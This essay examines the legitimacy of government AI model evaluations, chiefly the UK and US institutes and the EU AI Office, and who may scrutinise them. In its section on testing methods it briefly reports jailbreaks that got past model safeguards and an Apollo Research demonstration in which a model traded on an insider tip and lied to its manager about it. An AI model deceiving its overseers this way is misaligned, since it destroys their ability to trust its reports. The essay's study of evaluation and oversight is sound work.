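# The legitimacy of government AI model evaluations: who may scrutinise them, and whose standards they apply

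## Government evaluations of AI models and what would make them legitimate

In a government evaluation of an AI model, a state body runs or commissions a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer builds in to stop people misusing the model. Since late 2023, a number of governments have created bodies to test the most advanced models. Most were first called "AI safety institutes", and several now have other names. They report to ministers, to the companies that made the models and, in part, to the public.

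Most government bodies that evaluate AI models cannot order a company to change a model or hold it back, but ministers, companies and other governments still act on their findings. The legitimacy of these evaluations depends on whether people have good reason to accept the findings, which a technically good test alone does not establish.

### From obtaining a model to reporting on it

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it could not test every model that companies released. It therefore chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities, based on rough proxies such as the computing power that went into training and how widely people would be able to use the model.

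The institute then needs access to the model. Anyone can use a released model, but the developer has to grant access to an unreleased one, which developers in Britain and the United States do voluntarily. The American institute, for example, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

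Testing takes four main forms. Automated tests put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. A set used to compare models is called a benchmark. In one early exercise, the UK institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Tests like this are broad but shallow, and evaluators use them mainly to decide where experts should investigate further.

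In red-teaming, specialists spend time probing a model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the UK institute got past the safeguards of the models of the day immediately with basic prompting. More elaborate "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round safeguards, took a couple of hours.

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person do something harmful, compared with existing tools such as a search engine. It needs a comparison group, which evaluators do not always have. The institute and the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and had experts score language models on each. The institute concluded that the models might make a novice more capable at a limited number of tasks. But it acknowledged that no novices had attempted the tasks unaided, so its conclusion about uplift rested on expert opinion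 rather than measurement.

Agent tests examine systems that work with little supervision, planning over many steps and using tools such as web browsers. In a demonstration by Apollo Research, a research group working with the institute, a model managed a fictional company's share portfolio and received an insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. The institute warned that a single staged example can't be used to estimate how often models would behave this way in real use. All these figures come from 2023, so they show how the methods work but are no guide to current models.

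An evaluation report reflects a good deal of judgement as well as the raw score. Evaluators have to decide what a test is for, which settings to use, and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early.

After an evaluation, the institute gives the developer feedback and publishes selected results. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests, and it withholds proprietary and security-sensitive findings.

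The institute has also been unusually clear about the limits of its evaluations. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the institute is not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute repeated all three points the following year. It described itself as a "secondary check" and offered developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

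### The institutes and their legal standing

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British body to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Parliament never legislated for the institute. Ministers set it up, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and could presumably close it.

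The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. The department given there may be out of date, since by October 2026 the government was publishing the AI minister's speeches under a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That month the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

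The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

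The body changed its name a second time in 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and NIST's website now lists the body as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, "US CAISI" means the body under either of its later names. The "US" distinguishes it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials.

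US CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story published in Spanish by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Their purposes also differ. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said the US centre's focus areas included the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and the tracking of competition with China.

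The US has no comprehensive federal AI law governing the testing of AI models. The nearest thing is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which Slaughter and May describe in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Under the order, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

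In April 2024, Canada's government promised C$50 million for an institute, which it launched that November. Like the British and American bodies, it does research and testing but does not regulate.

Unlike its counterparts in the UK and US, the European Union's AI Office, which began work in early 2024, has a statute behind it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and pursue fines, whereas a developer that turns away UK AISI breaks no law. Araujo and colleagues describe the Office as regulating the whole European AI market, which overstates its role a little because national authorities in the member states share the work.

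The institutes also meet as a group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Rost thinks the Network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing. In 2026 the Network still finished its first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting capabilities. Evaluators do not have to follow its recommendations.

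### What legitimacy is, and what it is not

An evaluation can be legitimate in the normative sense, meaning that others have good reason to accept it, or in the perceived sense, meaning that they do accept it. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but normative legitimacy has to be established by argument. Because an institute can also win acceptance through good publicity, someone designing an evaluation should aim for normative legitimacy and hope that acceptance follows.

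Rost gives a version of the normative definition that comes from political philosophy, under which those who govern must be able to justify their decisions with reasons accessible to the people the decisions bind. An evaluation binds nobody, so the definition must be adapted somewhat. Here, the reasons must be accessible to those who will rely on the result and those the model puts at risk, many of whom will never deal with its developer.

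Legitimacy is different from accuracy (the result is right), legality (the institute had lawful authority to run the test) and trust (some people have confidence in it). A test can have all three and still lack legitimacy, as an example from the United States shows. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Suppose that US CAISI tests a new model under this framework and measures its hacking ability accurately. The test is lawful, since the developer agreed to it and the president's order provides for it. The developer also trusts the testers, having worked with them for months.

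Such a model might help someone steal a hospital's patient records, for example, yet the hospital's administrator cannot find out what the testers looked for, what they would have counted as alarming, or who made those decisions. She may be wrong to doubt the result, but nobody has given her a reason to accept it.

An institute can follow a fair and open procedure, invite criticism and respond to it, and still reach the wrong conclusion. In that case, it was still reasonable for people to accept the conclusion.

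### Where legitimacy comes from

The standard vocabulary for legitimacy comes from scholars of the European Union, who have long worried that it makes decisions for people who have little say in them. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when people's preferences shape them (government *by* the people) and output legitimacy when they effectively solve people's problems (government *for* the people). In 2013, Vivien Schmidt argued that this distinction left out the process in between. She added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how competently, openly, accountably and inclusively that process runs.

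Input legitimacy concerns who had a say in which dangers an evaluation tests for and how much risk is too much. UK AISI said its early agenda took shape through "engagement across industry and academia", a description that doesn't mention the wider public. Throughput legitimacy concerns how the test is conducted: whether the evaluators follow stated rules, record what they did, disclose conflicts of interest and deal with objections. Output legitimacy concerns whether the results are any good and help anyone avoid harm.

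Defenders of expert-led testing justify it by the quality of its results, and they have a case. The public cannot judge a virology test. Some of the work also requires secret knowledge, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued from the start that only governments can run evaluations touching national security. On this view, people should accept the institute's findings because they are usually right, just as they accept a safety engineer's.

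Outsiders can seldom tell whether an AI evaluation was right. Rost stresses that a test can show a model has some capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If an institute finds nothing alarming and no disaster follows, the test may have been good or everyone may have been lucky. Unlike an engineer, who can point to bridges that stand, an institute has a record made up largely of events that did not happen, for reasons nobody can fully trace. Its claim to output legitimacy therefore depends partly on throughput legitimacy, because people who cannot check the answer need some assurance about how the evaluators reached it. This fits Schmidt's view that a sound process cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, but a biased or incompetent process discredits both results and participation.

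Accountability is the part of throughput that most concerns outsiders. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This yields three parts:

- Information: the forum learns what the institute did, including which tests it ran and which it left out.
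- Debate: the institute has to answer questions about its conduct and defend its choices.
- Judgement: the forum reaches a verdict, and something can follow from it, such as a cut in funding, a change of leadership or an order to repeat the work.

A body that publishes a great deal and answers to no one has met only the condition of information.

Rost has applied these ideas to UK AISI, using a scale from "strong" through "adequate" and "strained" to "failing". Rost rates the institute's legitimacy as strained, largely because it has no statutory basis and its mandate has shifted, but considers its accountability adequate because of its published reports, open-source testing software and parliamentary scrutiny.

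These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and the accountability rating mixes a developer's accountability to its evaluator with the evaluator's accountability to the public. An institute can do well on one and badly on the other. When Rost scores the US regulator of medical devices, "judgement" means the regulator's power to recall a manufacturer's product, whereas the evidence for UK AISI is mostly about Parliament questioning the institute. Rost's evidence on UK AISI's accountability to the public is decent for information and debate, but it includes no case in which the institute suffered any consequence.

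### Why advice that binds nobody needs legitimacy

One could object that all this is excessive for a body that only gives opinions. UK AISI bans nothing, so anyone who dislikes one of its opinions can ignore it, as they could a think tank's.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI development might be nearing a dangerous tipping point. He was drawing on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

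Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails. He also offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The letter was a judgement about trends, not the result of any single test, but its weight came from the institute's standing as the body that tests the models.

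The influence may soon become more formal. In 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed that ministers decide what risks society accepts, UK AISI supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator have the power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would still have no binding power, but its findings could be the reason a product is allowed onto the market or kept off it.

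The comparison with a think tank also fails because a rival can usually repeat a think tank's doubtful study, while hardly anyone can repeat a test that used classified knowledge on an unreleased model. Readers therefore have to take the institute's word to a degree they would not accept from a private body. The public may also read more into a government evaluation than the government intends. "The state tested this model before launch" sounds like a seal of approval, no matter how often UK AISI denies giving one.

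The objection does get something right, which is that the demand should be proportionate. A body that advises needs less legitimacy than one that can shut down a product, and an exploratory study needs less than a finding on which ministers are about to act. The more others will rely on an evaluation, and the less able they are to check it for themselves, the better the answers its judge should expect to these questions:

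1. Who can examine the evaluation, and can they demand documents, put questions and impose consequences?
2. What does each audience get to see, and is it enough for the decision that the audience has to make?
3. If the institute has published its results, did the people exposed to the risk have any say before it did so?
4. Which value judgements went into the choice of risks, benchmarks and thresholds, and who made them?
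5. How did outside experts and affected people take part, and did anything change because of them?
6. How far does the evaluator depend on the companies whose models it tests and on the government that pays for it?

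## Who should be able to scrutinise an evaluation, and with what powers

An MP who hears that a state institute has tested a new AI model may want to know which model and what the testers found. A university researcher may want to rerun the test, and the company that built the model may want a finding corrected. They need different powers. Five matter here: reading the record of an evaluation, questioning the people who did it, replicating the test, appealing against a decision, and compelling someone to hand over information or to act. Reading and replicating give a forum information, questioning is what Bovens called debate, and appeals and orders give the forum's judgement some force.

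Few of those with a claim to scrutinise an evaluation need all five powers. Some have a claim because they are accountable for the evaluation, some because they would be harmed if it were wrong, and some because they have the skill to spot errors.

### Ministers

Ministers pay for the evaluations, act on them and answer for them to Parliament, so they need to read everything, including the secret parts, and to question the testers. They should also be able to set priorities, but not to change a finding. Deciding whether to spend more on testing for cyber-attack risks or for fraud risks, for example, is partly a political choice.

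British ministers have all the powers they need to scrutinise the institute's evaluations, and no statute protects the findings from them. They can also change the institute's purpose without asking anyone. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about the institute's new name and focus ten days after announcing them.

### Parliament

Parliament's claim to scrutinise evaluations rests on its duty to hold ministers to account and its control of public money. It scrutinises government mainly through select committees, cross-party groups of MPs that can send for people and papers. But under the government's rules, civil servants appear before committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. UK AISI is part of a department, so ministers largely decide how much a committee learns about it.

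In April 2024 Greg Clark, chair of the science committee, asked in the Commons whether the institute had access to models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed any at its request. The secretary of state did not confirm which models the institute would test (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release.

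The committee took up the matter in its report of 28 May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It asked the government to disclose:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, and a summary of what it found
- whether the developers had changed their models as a result
- whether any developer had declined to make a change
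- which models the institute had failed to get access to, and why
- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their reasons.

The government could have answered most of this without revealing any test questions. An MP needs the answers to judge whether the institute is doing its job, because it can be hard to tell from outside whether developers follow its advice or ignore it.

After a general election, the new government replied in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), published on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that ministers said the institute was working with several developers but could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Ministers also promised to put the institute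 on a statutory footing, but no statute has followed. Another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, adds that the government was still negotiating access agreements with developers. Neither summary mentions a list of tested models or names any developer that had refused.

MPs have had little more success since. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told them that the institute had tested over 30 models since its creation (Narayan, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2026 the government gave the same total (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*), so MPs could not tell from these figures whether the institute had tested anything in between. In the same answer, the government credited the institute with "tangible changes" to models before release but gave no example.

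In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. The government has not kept to this consistently. That September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all humans’*. OpenAI may have agreed to this, but the government can evidently name a tested model when it wants to, so commercial sensitivity is a poor reason for never answering the question.

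The Business and Trade Committee also struggled to get a meeting with the institute, which it asked to see in July 2026 for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. By contrast, the Treasury Committee (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, about frontier AI models on 25 June and received a reply three weeks later (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). A letter is easier to arrange than a meeting, but the reply shows that a body doing secret work can answer a committee promptly.

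The institute's letter of 30 November 2026 reached MPs much faster. Its directors wrote to Burnham over the weekend, and he read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other select committees (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He then asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

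This was real disclosure, but the letter came out because the Prime Minister wanted it to. The passages he read out mentioned evidence that AI companies were speeding up their use of AI to build new models, but did not describe that evidence. The MPs in the room could question only Burnham, who had received the advice but had not done the work behind it.

### Information rights and the courts

Anyone can ask UK AISI for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because the institute is part of a government department. The department can refuse on several grounds, including national security (section 24), harm to the conduct of public affairs (section 36) and commercial interests (section 43). A requester who objects can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which can inspect the withheld records and order their release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

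Even where one of these three exemptions applies, the department must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should apply a similar test before they refuse to give Parliament information, but no commissioner or tribunal can overrule the refusal. A member of the public who files a request asking which models the institute has tested can therefore appeal a refusal to someone with the power to overrule it. An MP who asks the same question in the Commons has no such appeal, though the MP can file a request too.

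The ICO does not appear to have ruled on any request for the institute's evaluations, but two decisions in late 2025 about the institute's parent department suggest how it might rule. The first, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), concerned a request for information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment by its cloud-computing arm. The department released part of the information, and the commissioner let it withhold the rest under sections 36 and 43.

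The other request, which the ICO (2025) files under social media, was for a report that the department had refused to release on national security grounds. While the commissioner was investigating, the department gave the complainant the report with some passages redacted, and the commissioner then upheld the redactions. The complainant formally lost but got more of the report than the department had first offered, and possibly most of it.

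The department has also answered questions about the institute itself. In September 2024, someone asked about the guests and budget for a conference the institute was organising in San Francisco, and the department released part of the information within a week (DSIT's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024)). However, budgets and guest lists are very different from test results.

Freedom of information law gives people access to existing records, but no right to an explanation. An official can therefore comply fully with the Act by releasing a badly designed test, without explaining why it was designed that way.

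Courts have a narrower role. In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and does not usually assess the quality of its science. The judge also has little to overturn if an evaluation is not binding. If a new regulator could block a model because of UK AISI's findings, as MPs proposed in 2026, the developer would need a right of appeal, and the court hearing it would have to see the evidence.

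### Sector regulators and the tested developer

Sector regulators have a claim to scrutinise evaluations because they are the ones who can act on the findings. Ofcom regulates online services and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates financial firms, and both will encounter products built on the models that UK AISI tests. The Financial Conduct Authority told the science committee's inquiry that increasingly complex models would need more testing and validation. A regulator should be able to read any finding that bears on its work, question the testers about it and ask for further tests.

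At present this depends on goodwill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the government's institute co-ordinates with Ofcom and often speaks to its representatives. But that July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, described the government's institute as disconnected from regulatory action and called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

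A developer can argue that it should have a role in scrutinising an evaluation because it knows the model best and a mistaken finding could cost it a great deal of money. It should see the findings before publication and have a chance to correct factual errors. If it still disagrees, it should be able to publish its objections alongside the result, but it should not have a veto. If the finding leads to a binding order, the developer should also be able to appeal.

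In Britain, the developer already gets feedback and can discuss it with the testers. It can also withhold its next model from UK AISI, a power that no statute gave it. Apart from ministers, only the company being evaluated can quickly penalise UK AISI for a report it dislikes.

### What a statute changes: the European Union

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can evaluate a model to check that the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already demanded do not settle the matter. It can also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU.

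The Commission can demand access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

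A scientific panel of experts supports this work. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to demand that a developer provide information the panel needs. An alert gives the Commission grounds for an evaluation but does not oblige it to start one.

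The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. This gives it expertise it may lack, but experts who have helped to run a test are badly placed to judge it afterwards. In any case, the panel's job is to monitor the models, not to audit the Commission.

Developers get procedural rights in return. Before taking a measure against a developer, the Commission must give it at least ten working days to respond, except in an emergency. It must give exact reasons for its decision and explain how the developer can challenge it. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the developer its preliminary findings.

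The developer can then go to the EU's courts, which can annul an unlawful decision and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, and look for obvious errors, without redoing the assessment. A developer with a good scientific argument might therefore still lose, but the Commission would have to show its evidence to a judge.

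Outsiders have much less power. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. An ordinary person can complain to a national authority but will find it hard to challenge a Commission decision in court, because someone the decision is not addressed to must usually show that it affects them directly and individually. The hospital administrator in the earlier example would be better protected in the EU because somebody could force the developer to submit to a test, but she would find it hardly any easier to find out whether the test was good.

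The Commission's enforcement powers are only months old, so it is too early to say how boldly it will use them.

### Other countries' institutes

A model tested in London or Washington will soon be in use in Nairobi and Singapore. Institutes there have a claim to scrutinise the evaluation because their citizens face the risks, and they are among the few bodies with the skill to check it. They should be able to read the methods and replicate at least some of the results.

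In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) considers how much the British and American institutes should tell institutes in other countries. She sees benefits in sharing. Institutes that agree on methods place fewer conflicting demands on companies and make it harder for a developer to move to wherever standards are weakest. They can also avoid duplicating one another's work. But a leak could help a rival state or a criminal, and a company that no longer trusts an institute with its secrets may stop sharing them.

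Thurnherr therefore asks two questions about each kind of information: is it proprietary or sensitive, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Where the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case. She sorts the main kinds of information as follows:

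- **Share by default:** standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect platform, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of future capabilities, and test results once a model is on the market.
- **Withhold for now:** test results before release, access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

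Detailed methods fall in the middle group because they may include elicitation techniques. A foreign institute needs these techniques to repeat a test properly, but they could also help a criminal get the same model to do dangerous work.

This is a sensible scheme for deciding what is in the interest of Britain and the United States, which is the question Thurnherr set herself, but it is a rather weak answer to what other countries are owed. She would freely share material that helps a foreign institute run its own tests, but she either rules out sharing what it would need to check a British result or leaves this uncertain. If UK AISI judged a new model's hacking skills to be unremarkable, Kenya's institute would have to trust that judgement until the model was released.

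Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so misses the same things. That is a good reason to let foreign institutes run their own tests, and to give at least some of them early access to models. She accepts that the balance could shift if institutes gained powers to compel companies, since they would then need the companies' goodwill less. The EU, which belongs to the Network, now has such powers.

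In practice, sharing seems to follow Thurnherr's advice to favour close allies. UK AISI and US CAISI have worked together with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' systems, and UK AISI reports that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In February 2025 ministers told Parliament that UK AISI would share its research with Britain's allies (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Burnham later offered the institute's expertise to a broader group of countries, but expertise is in Thurnherr's first group, and he did not offer them the results of tests on unreleased models.

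### Independent researchers and people exposed to the risks

Independent researchers have a claim to scrutinise evaluations because they can find mistakes that ministers and MPs would miss, and have less reason to overlook them. They need to be able to read the methods in enough detail to criticise them and, where it is safe, to rerun the tests. The British government partly promised this in 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute, described it as working for the public interest and said it would make its work available to the world.

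Outside researchers can use UK AISI's open-source software on any released model, but they cannot repeat a pre-release test that relied on confidential questions and special access. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators in 2024 usually had to type prompts into a model much as a customer would, without seeing its training data. UK AISI's more recent access to companies' internal tools should make its tests better, but also harder to repeat for anyone without the same access. One remedy would be to let a few outside researchers repeat a sample of the tests on UK AISI's premises.

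People exposed to the risks have the most basic claim to scrutinise an evaluation, since they will bear the harm if the evaluators are wrong. Few of them will want to rerun a virology test, but they need an account they can understand and use, a way to raise dangers the testers may have missed, and an answer when they do. At present they can read what the institute publishes, file an information request or, if they live in Britain, write to their MP, but the institute has no duty to respond to their concerns.

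### The claims compared

The table below shows what each claimant should be able to do under each of the three parts of accountability, and how far it can do so with UK AISI today.

| Claimant | Should be able to | Information today | Debate today | Judgement today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Read everything, question, set priorities | Full access | Can question staff at any time | Can cut funding, replace the leadership or close the institute |
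| Parliament | Read (secret material under safeguards), question, compel answers | Published work and whatever ministers release | Hearings and written questions, which ministers can decline to answer | Can criticise, refuse funds or legislate; no routine sanction |
| ICO, tribunals and courts | Read disputed records, compel disclosure, overturn unlawful decisions | Can obtain records in a dispute | Legal argument only | Can order disclosure; do not judge scientific quality |
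| Sector regulators | Read relevant findings, question, request tests | What the institute chooses to share | Informal contact | None over the institute; can act against firms they regulate |
| Tested developer | Read and correct findings, appeal against binding orders | Feedback on its own model | Direct discussion with the testers | Can withhold its next model |
| Other countries' institutes | Read methods, question, replicate | Shared standards and tools; more for close allies | Meetings of the Network and bilateral work | Can reject a finding and run their own tests |
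| Independent researchers | Read methods, question, replicate | Published results and open-source software | Can criticise in public; no right to a reply | Damage to the institute's reputation |
| People exposed to the risks | Read a usable account, question, complain and get a reply | Published results and information requests | Through an MP, if they have one | Voting, if they live in Britain |

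Among those who claim a right to scrutinise the institute, ministers and developers have the most power over it and the most to lose from an unwelcome finding, while the people best placed to notice a scientific error have almost no power over it.

### Whether scrutiny by ministers and Parliament is enough

There is a respectable case that scrutiny by ministers and Parliament is enough. Ministers and MPs are elected, whereas researchers and campaign groups represent only themselves. Ministers can see secret material without putting it at risk, and Parliament can change the law if it dislikes what ministers do. Extra scrutineers take up scarce experts' time and make leaks more likely. They may also deter developers, whose co-operation is voluntary. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the Lords that the institute has early access to models because developers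 respect it.

The British record since 2024 suggests otherwise. Parliament is supposed to check ministers, but nearly everything it learns about unpublished evaluations comes from ministers, who have repeatedly declined to tell it the basic facts. MPs learn important things, as they did from the November letter, only when the government chooses to tell them.

Ministers also have interests of their own. The department that ran the institute in 2025 was also discussing an £8 billion investment with Amazon, whose cloud-computing arm had agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit. There is no evidence that this affected any evaluation. But Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, told the science committee that the state should test models partly because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". By the same reasoning, a government that wants investment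 from these companies has a commercial motive, which is a reason not to rely on it entirely.

Ministers and MPs cannot tell a good test from a bad one without help. If they asked why the institute chose a certain benchmark, they could receive a confident answer and miss flaws that any specialist would notice.

Most of these problems could be fixed without the institute publishing anything dangerous. The government could name the models the institute has tested once they are on the market, and commit to a firm deadline for replying to committees. A few security-cleared scientists from outside government could repeat a sample of the tests and report to a committee of MPs as well as to the minister. Parliament already has a similar arrangement for the intelligence agencies. Members of its Intelligence and Security Committee read classified material and publish reports, from which the Prime Minister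 can remove sensitive passages. Ordinary select committees have no equivalent right to read classified material.

The science committee's hardest request is to name developers that refuse access. While testing is voluntary, public naming could push a reluctant company to withdraw altogether. Giving a committee the names in confidence would be less risky and would let MPs see whether the voluntary system was working. If they found routine refusals, they would have a strong argument for giving Britain powers similar to the EU's.

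## What to disclose to each audience

People who examine an evaluation need different details because they make different decisions. A hospital administrator choosing an AI product needs to know whether the testers found a danger that could affect her patients, and how sure they were. A researcher who suspects a test was badly designed needs the method and the raw results. The developer needs to know exactly how the testers got past its safeguards so that it can fix them, and almost nobody else should know until it has.

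Under layered disclosure, an evaluator gives each audience a different level of detail, following rules it has stated in advance. Without such rules, the evaluator can choose which results to publish after seeing them, and readers can't tell whether it withheld the rest out of honest caution or because they didn't suit it.

### The Canadian proposal

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluations should be transparent, but not on what evaluators should share. The Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists that as an open question. Canada's institute has since offered an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

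The proposal starts from a default of maximum transparency, so anyone who wants to withhold something has to justify it. Every evaluator, whether a company, a research group or a government, would publish at least:

- why it ran the test, and the kind of use to which the results apply
- the method, including what the test measures and how the evaluator scored it
- the exact model or system tested, with its version and settings
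- the limitations of the results, including their statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest.

Some of these disclosures take more work than they seem to. A test that asks a model each dangerous question once shows how the model responds to a casual user. A criminal might rephrase the question hundreds of times until the model answers, so a reassuring result from single attempts is weak evidence of how the model would respond to him. Scoring needs similar care. If another language model marked the answers, ISED wants the evaluator to give that model's version and instructions, and to say how far people checked the marking.

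ISED then sorts readers into three groups. The public gets enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model. "Trusted actors", such as governments, networks of evaluators and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive information under controls. Developers receive detailed findings, including vulnerabilities.

This is a sound basic scheme, but it treats trusted actors as one audience when their needs differ. Kenya's institute would need the questions and the testing software to rerun a British test, whereas a committee of MPs would mostly want to know what the British institute found and whether the developer acted on it. ISED also leaves evaluators to decide what to withhold, and does not suggest that anyone review those decisions. An institute could therefore adopt transparency as its default and still withhold most information.

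### Other reporting standards

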